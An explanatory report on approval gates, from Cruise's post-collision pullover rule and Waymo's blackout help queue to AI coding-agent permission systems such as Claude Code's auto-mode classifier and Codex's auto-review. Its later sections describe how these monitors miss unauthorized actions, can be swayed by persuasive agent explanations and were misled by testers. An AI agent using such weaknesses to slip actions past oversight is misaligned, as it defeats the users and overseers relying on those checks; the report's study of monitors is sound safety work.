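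| 1.78 | Cruise car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | Cruise car starts to pull over | rising to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a degraded state | falling |
| 8.8 | Cruise car stops for good | 0 |

Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her, but it concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have gone on to pull over without investigating.

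Stanford CIS (2024), a technology law center, cautions that Cruise published the analysis with heavy redactions and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Those are good reasons to be careful with Exponent's view that the first impact was unavoidable, especially since Exponent also calculated that braking as soon as the woman landed in the lane would have prevented it. Exponent's account of the pullover deserves more confidence because there Exponent blames its own client's software.

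### Why the software chose to pull over

After a collision, the software chose a response according to what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The unredacted passages suggest that for this collision the choice worked roughly as follows:

```
Where was the impact?
|-- front --> emergency stop, then stay put
|-- side  --> Is the car already in an acceptable place
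              to stop, in the outermost lane?
              |-- yes --> stay put
              |-- no  --> pull over
```

The software got both answers wrong. It inferred the point of impact from the objects its lidar, a laser sensor, had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

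Even with the second answer, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another.

One part of the rule worked. The software had stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect its response, because it treated any object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible person. Cruise's engineers had assumed the worst when the software couldn't identify what the car had hit, but not when it couldn't determine where the object was. Zabolotnii's third gate value, "unknown," would have covered the second case too. Alternatively, the rule could have kept the car still after an impact with a possible person on any side, in which case neither the leg nor the map would have affected the response.

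A monitor designed to detect mechanical problems ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the mismatch triggered a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor couldn't identify a person, but its wheel-speed measurements didn't depend on the lidar.

### Asking for help without waiting for it

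The car contacted Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona for help but started to pull over without waiting for a reply. The staff had a video link within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. According to Cruise's notes from a later interview, one staff member saw the woman thrown onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps." A short wait would probably have prevented the dragging.

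Waiting would have done very little harm by comparison. Suppose dragging a trapped person does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute. Then waiting a minute is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 1 in 10,000. Just after a car has hit a person, the chance is far higher than that.

It isn't clear why the car was allowed to move at all. Exponent's published text mentions only the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise may have been responding to public criticism. Emergency crews had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. If that was the reason, Cruise reduced a frequent nuisance by accepting a rare but much more serious danger.

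The complaints raised a real safety concern. In December 2022, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became stuck, and concluded that both can increase the risk of a crash. But a rule that holds a car in place only after it may have hit a person would rarely block anyone. Cruise said the pedestrian injury in this case was its first in over five million miles.

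### The recall and the suspended permit

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). The company said that the car would have stayed still on 2 October with the updated version. It estimated that the old software could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That isn't very rare for a fleet, since 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

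California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Cruise acknowledged that the DMV acted partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show officials the full video but never pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in three meetings.

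The state's Public Utilities Commission then ordered Cruise to explain why it shouldn't be penalized. By January 2024, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. It is hard to say how much of this followed from the pullover rule, because most of the official anger concerned what Cruise had left out.

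### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may first ask remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In the 2025 outage, so many cars asked at once that requests piled up, and the late answers added to the congestion.

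Waymo says its cars "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how many people were answering them, or how many cars got stuck, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. If 140 cars had got stuck, the success rate would still have been 98%, but 140 stationary cars can block a lot of intersections. The 7,000 may also include crossings made only after a long wait.

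Asking for confirmation that a signal is dark is reasonable on an ordinary day. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that a car's cameras fail to detect a working light once in 1,000 approaches. When a signal looks dark, the chance that it is dark is then only about 50%, and a car that treats a working red light as a four-way stop could drive into cross traffic. In a district where 90% of the signals have lost power, a signal that looks dark is dark more than 99.9% of the time. Confirmation therefore adds almost nothing during a blackout, although that is when the cars request it most.

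Waymo's main change was to begin giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively." This makes sense, but police officers were directing traffic at some intersections, and there a car should follow the officer even if it knows the power is out.

### When requests outrun answers

Waymo hasn't published figures for its queue, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the remote staff can answer 60 requests an hour and normally receive 30. If requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer, and the staff work like a single responder, the average wait before someone starts on a request is:

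```
wait in hours = requests per hour / (capacity × (capacity − requests per hour))
```

At 30 requests an hour, the average wait is one minute. At 54 an hour, it is nine minutes, even though the staff still have spare capacity. Above 60, the queue keeps growing, so there is no stable average.

Now suppose a power cut raises the number of requests to 300 an hour. The staff fall behind by 240 an hour:

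| Time since the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 1 hour |
| 30 minutes | 120 | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 240 | 4 hours |
| 2 hours | 480 | 8 hours |

If the power returns after two hours and requests fall back to 30 an hour, the staff need another 16 hours to clear the backlog, unless the cars cancel requests that are no longer needed.

A planner who looked only at ordinary days would not have expected this. If cars send requests independently and the fleet averages 30 an hour, more than 60 will arrive in the same hour only about once in 250 years. That calculation doesn't apply during a power cut, which can prompt every car in the area to send a request. The reliability figures for Salem's two breakers were wrong for the same reason, since one maintenance problem could disable both.

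Cars waiting for help can also block other cars, which adds to the queue. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the outage, so staff might have to release particular cars before others could move. That is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car as a separate case. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may reach a car that is boxed in by another much further down the queue.

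### Safe for one car, unsafe for many

A car that waits a minute at a dark signal does little harm, because traffic can usually get around it. On a street with two lanes in each direction, two such cars side by side block all traffic in that direction. Two stopped cars can therefore do more than twice the harm of one, and testing one car at a time won't reveal this.

Safety rules for self-driving cars are mostly written for one car at a time. A central one is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Waymo designed its cars to handle dark signals, so a car could meet one without leaving its domain. But whether anyone was free to answer that car's request for help depended on what the rest of the fleet was doing. An operator could add a separate gating rule for this by sending no more cars into an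 area once the queue of requests passes a certain length.

Matching 300 requests an hour would take at least five times the normal staff, most of them idle on ordinary days. Answering each question once would take fewer people. If the 300 requests in the example came from 50 intersections, and staff gave one answer per intersection, they would need to give only 50 answers and could keep up. Waymo's outage information covers a larger area, a whole district. But one mistaken shared answer affects every car that receives it.

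The cars also need a rule for when a request goes unanswered. Zabolotnii's rule, that an AI agent defers or stops when nobody answers, suits an invoice better than a car with traffic behind it. After a possible collision with a person, the car should keep waiting. At a dark traffic signal, it could pull over if there is room, or treat the intersection as a four-way stop once the way is clear. It would have more options if it sent the request before reaching the intersection.

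Requests after a collision also need to go to the front of the queue. Otherwise, in the example, a car with someone trapped underneath could wait four hours behind requests about traffic lights. An earthquake could easily produce both kinds of request at once.

Waymo eventually used a fallback for the whole fleet. As the outage continued and officials urged people to stay off the roads, it suspended service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park. It then brought them back to its depots in waves, which kept them from causing another traffic jam. Parking the fleet earlier would have kept more cars out of the way, but it would also have stranded passengers in outages that turned out to be short.

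### California's new rules

California approved new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* dates the first draft to April 2025, eight months before the blackout, so the rules began as a response to earlier problems. Several of them nevertheless apply to fleets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists these changes:

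- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to self-driving vehicles electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.
- Remote staff must meet new standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilized.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates, when public safety requires it.

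The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The 30-second limit protects a firefighter who needs a car moved, but it doesn't cover the requests that cars send to staff, which piled up in December. A company could meet the 30-second limit by keeping a few people on a separate line while hundreds of cars waited. The limit on fleet size could help more if the DMV uses it to keep the number of cars in proportion to the available staff.

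An order to clear an area is a gating rule that applies to every car there at once. The two-minute deadline applies to the company's instruction, and a car boxed in by traffic may take much longer to leave. Hundreds of cars leaving by the same few streets could also create a new jam at the boundary. Officials can reduce that risk by closing an area before it fills up, but they need to know early that cars are getting stuck. The immobilization reports will help with planning but arrive too late to guide a decision during an outage.

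## Approval rules for AI software agents

During December's outage, Waymo's remote staff received more questions than they could answer at once. People who use coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a computer, get dozens or even hundreds of permission requests every day, most of them harmless. In 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a second AI model answer many of these requests. Both have published error rates, although each company measured its own product.

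### From a proposed command to a decision

An agent acts by requesting a tool, for example to read a file, run a command, make a payment or delete a record. The software around the agent intercepts the request before the tool runs, so a rule can allow it, refuse it or send it to a person to decide.

The simplest approval rules are fixed lists. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own network settings for its coding agent, Codex. These settings allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Lists are fast and predictable, but a list of commands matches the name of a command, not its effects. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows any Python program, including one that wipes a database.

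Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Its newer "auto mode" applies lists first and then a classifier, an AI model that labels each action as acceptable or not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the sequence:

```
Is the tool unable to change anything, or does a narrow
rule written by the user allow the action?
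|-- yes --> run
|-- no  --> Is it an edit to a file inside the project?
            |-- yes --> run
            |-- no  --> Does a fast yes-or-no check flag it?
                        |-- no  --> run
                        |-- yes --> Does a slower check, which
                                    reasons step by step, flag it too?
                                    |-- no  --> run
                                    |-- yes --> block
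```

The classifier checks the action against more than 20 block rules, such as those covering irreversible deletion. It then checks for a listed exception, and finally for evidence that the user authorized the action. This part of the rule is compensatory, because a clear request can make up for a command's danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes a gate, under which the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To override this gate, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

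The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. A persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to make a bad decision, and adding explanations and tool output made it less accurate in Anthropic's tests. When it received only the commands, it wrongly approved the fewest actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

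### Two checks in series

In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Unauthorized actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both checks flag it, much as a reactor with a two-of-two vote shuts down only if both channels trip. The second check prevents most of the wrong blocks, but it also lets through some actions that should have been blocked.

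The 17% is the most realistic measure of wrong passes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any cases that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier may accept this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the request doesn't mention. These errors come from the compensatory part of the rule, in which weak evidence of consent outweighs a danger the classifier has recognized.

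Auto mode blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but most of its blocks can still be wrong when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five of every six blocks would be wrong. This is tolerable because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

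Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* cites a customer that found a block in about 10% of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each would contain a block even if every action were harmless.

### Codex: a boundary, then a reviewer

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. By default, the agent has no network access and can usually change files only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. In Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent decides whether an action may go outside the sandbox.

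*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

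To estimate wrong blocks, the team ran the reviewer on requests that users had already approved. It approved 99.1% of them. Some of the 0.9% it blocked may not be wrong blocks, because users may have approved dangerous requests without reading them. To estimate wrong passes, the team used synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. The reviewer allowed 9.7% of these. Anthropic's classifier allowed 17% in its own test, but this doesn't show that the reviewer is better, because that test used a different and much smaller set of real cases.

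The reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, so a user who widens the sandbox leaves fewer actions for the reviewer to check. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends allowing specific commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, instead of every command that starts with "python."

A user can override a refusal by selecting a recently refused action and approving it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry still goes to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the organization's policy doesn't let users permit such actions. If the reviewer runs out of time, Codex reports a timeout rather than a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous. This timeout result is similar to "unknown," the third value in Zabolotnii's gates.

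### How approval becomes a habit

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests in the March figures and 97% in the August figures. Like the override rate for drug alerts, the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

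| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have caught 89.6%, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit would produce such a drop, because when nearly every request is harmless, approving without reading almost always gives the right result, and people get steady practice in doing it. Part of the drop could also come from testers who click quickly, since they may reach their fiftieth request sooner.

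The testers weren't working on their own projects, so their mistakes couldn't damage their own work, and people protecting their own files might do better. The published results also don't compare how many harmless commands each side refused. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything, but Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

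Users are much less likely to approve when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for changes, so the rejection rate doesn't measure safety. But it suggests that people pay attention when a question is infrequent and concerns something they care about.

Frequent approval requests also lead users to remove the gate. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found the same tendency at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python." F-16 pilots had likewise switched off warning systems that interrupted them too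 often. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores the broadest allow rules because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so differences in the work or the grading could explain part of the gap.

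Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do so for long.

### When a correction invalidates an approval

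A blocked agent usually proposes a different action, which goes through the checks as a new request. Some gates instead correct the action themselves, and this can undermine approvals other gates have already given. Besanson studies this problem in a program that reorders stock.

Suppose the agent may spend up to £75 on an order and proposes to buy ten units, listed in the company's records at £5 each. The authority gate approves the order, but the evidence gate finds that the recorded cost is out of date and replaces it with the current one, £10.

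| | As proposed | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | £5 | £10 |
| Value of ten units | £50 | £100 |
| Within the £75 limit? | yes | no |

Both gates worked correctly, but the authority gate approved a £50 order and the agent is about to place one for £100. Conversely, if the record said £10 and the correct cost were £5, the authority gate would block an order that is within the limit at the correct cost.

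Besanson's remedy has two stages. First, the evidence gate makes its correction and the program recalculates everything that depends on it, such as the order's value. Then every gate, including the evidence gate, judges the corrected order, and the strictest response applies. He argues that this guarantees that no executed order violates a gate, under seven assumptions:

- Each gate gives the same answer whenever the action, evidence, context and stored data are the same.
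- The number of corrections is limited.
- Making the evidence correction twice has the same effect as making it once.
- The replacement value passes the evidence gate.
- The program recalculates every value that depends on the correction.
- Every relevant gate judges the final version of the action.
- Nothing that the gates rely on changes between the final check and execution.

The last assumption fails easily when several agents share a budget. If £100 remains and two agents each check a £60 order at the same time, both orders pass and the company overspends by £20. The first assumption suits gates that compare records with fixed limits, but an AI model may judge the same command differently on two occasions. The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically extend to AI reviewers like those in Claude Code and Codex.

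Besanson tested the procedure in a simulation based on real retail data with added errors. The simulation did not use an AI model, so it tested the rules rather than an agent's behavior. In one scenario, he set the spending limit midway between an order's value before and after correction. When each order was checked only once, 239 of 10,164 decisions broke a limit. With the second round of checks, no decision broke a limit in any of 30 runs. Because he designed the scenario to produce the failure, these results don't show how common the failure is in real companies.

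Rechecking also can't help if the replacement value is wrong but plausible. Besanson's evidence gate takes replacements from values it has previously accepted, so an error it missed can later return as a correction. In the simulation of daily orders, this happened an average of 14.7 times per run. When the program trusted a value only after three consistent readings in a row, the average fell to 0.2.

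### The order of two corrections

Besanson adds a second correction, which reduces the quantity if an order exceeds the remaining budget. In an example with the same ten units, the recorded cost is £5, the correct cost is £10, and £60 remains in the budget.

If the program corrects the cost first, the order's value rises to £100. That exceeds the budget, so the program then cuts the order to six units, worth £60. If the program checks the budget first, the order is worth only £50, so it leaves the quantity unchanged. The cost correction then raises the value to £100, which is £40 over budget.

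Besanson compared the two sequences at 243 grid points, covering every combination of three values each for the quantity, the recorded cost, the correct cost, the cost budget and a carbon budget. The results differed at 86 of them, or about 35%, and at 150 of 200 points he generated at random within the grid's limits. Both shares depend on the values he chose, so they do not estimate how often the results differ in practice, but a single case is enough to show that the order matters.

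Running every gate again would catch the £100 order. But if the program then blocked it, the company would not get the six units it could have afforded. Besanson recommends choosing the sequence of corrections deliberately and recording it in the company's policy. With three or more corrections, one can make another necessary again, and he doesn't offer a general solution for that case.

### Six reviewers and four rules

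Combining gates can also block too much. In February 2026, *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* compared ways of combining the judgments of six AI reviewers, three based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. The reviewers assessed six designs for a protocol that lets computers agree even when some are faulty or malicious. Each reviewer had a specialty, such as correctness, simplicity or efficiency, and gave every design a score between 0 and 1 and a vote to accept or veto it.

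| Rule | Designs accepted (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 0 |
| Intermediate rule, first version | 2 |
| Intermediate rule, revised | 3 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |

The reviewers designed the intermediate rule themselves after vetoes had blocked every design. The rule rejected a design if every reviewer rated another at least as highly and at least one rated the other higher, if it fell too far short of any reviewer's favorite, or if it had too little support. An objection could also block a design, but only if it identified a specific flaw that others could check. The reviewers then adjusted the rule's settings, and a third design passed.

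The failure of unanimity isn't surprising. If each reviewer independently vetoed 30% of designs, only 12% would get past all six. The average, by contrast, can be too lenient. By Besanson's threshold condition, a cutoff of 0.6 is too low to preserve a veto among six equal weights. A design that two reviewers scored at zero would still pass if the other four gave it full marks.

The study ran each rule only once, on designs chosen to provoke disagreement. It had no independent judgment of which designs deserved acceptance, so it can't show whether the vetoes wrongly blocked designs or the average wrongly accepted them, and accepting more designs isn't necessarily better.

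All six designs had also met four mandatory requirements, including fault tolerance and a limit on message traffic, before the reviewers voted. The rule that accepted all six was therefore a hybrid that applied gates first and then a score. The vetoes mostly reflected a conflict between reviewers who preferred clear proofs and those who preferred efficiency. Allowing a veto for every preference is likely to prevent a decision, but that isn't evidence against a veto for a missing permission.

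### Where harm depends on context

The same command can be routine or harmful. Uploading code to a team's private repository is ordinary work, but uploading it to a public one may reveal company secrets. A list that checks only for the upload command must allow both or block both. Anthropic had its classifier also check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. That one extra condition is enough, so this case doesn't yet require a weighted score.

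Shutting down a server is harder to reduce to a list. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes recording the server's traffic, its owner, the services connected to it, any protection labels and whether an incident is under way. The system then assesses the risk, which determines how strong an approval the action needs. The same shutdown command would therefore face different requirements for an idle test machine than for one that other services depend on. The paper also describes human approval of every action as a bottleneck.

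A hypothetical example shows how grading can help. Suppose an agent proposes to shut down 1,000 servers, ten of which are still in use. A risk score places 50 servers in its riskiest group, including nine of the ten in use. Assume that people approve every harmless shutdown and catch harmful ones at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, 17% if they get few requests and 5% if they get many.

| Rule | Servers in use that the agent shuts down | Idle servers left running |
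|---|---|---|
| A fixed list blocks every shutdown | 0 | 990 |
| A person approves each shutdown | about 9.5 | 0 |
| A person approves only the riskiest 50 | about 8.5 | 0 |
| The system blocks the riskiest 50 | 1 | 41 |

The fixed list protects every server in use but prevents the agent from doing its job. Sending a person fewer requests helps only slightly, because even an attentive tester missed most of the dangerous commands. Blocking the riskiest group works far better than either form of human approval and leaves 41 idle servers running instead of 990.

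It still shuts down one server in use, which might hold the company's only copy of its customer records. If the server's owners had marked it as protected, a separate gate for protected servers would prevent that loss, whatever the risk score. *Epi-Logic*, a conceptual proposal with no experimental results, also keeps triggers outside its score. It would use the score to gradually reduce what an agent may do without approval, so that a moderate concern doesn't stop all work.

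Users can read a fixed list and know in advance what it will block, but they can't do that with a model's assessment of risk. Trębacz and colleagues accept this loss of predictability in exchange for a reviewer that can consider context. They don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees, and their own testers found ways to mislead this one into approving commands.
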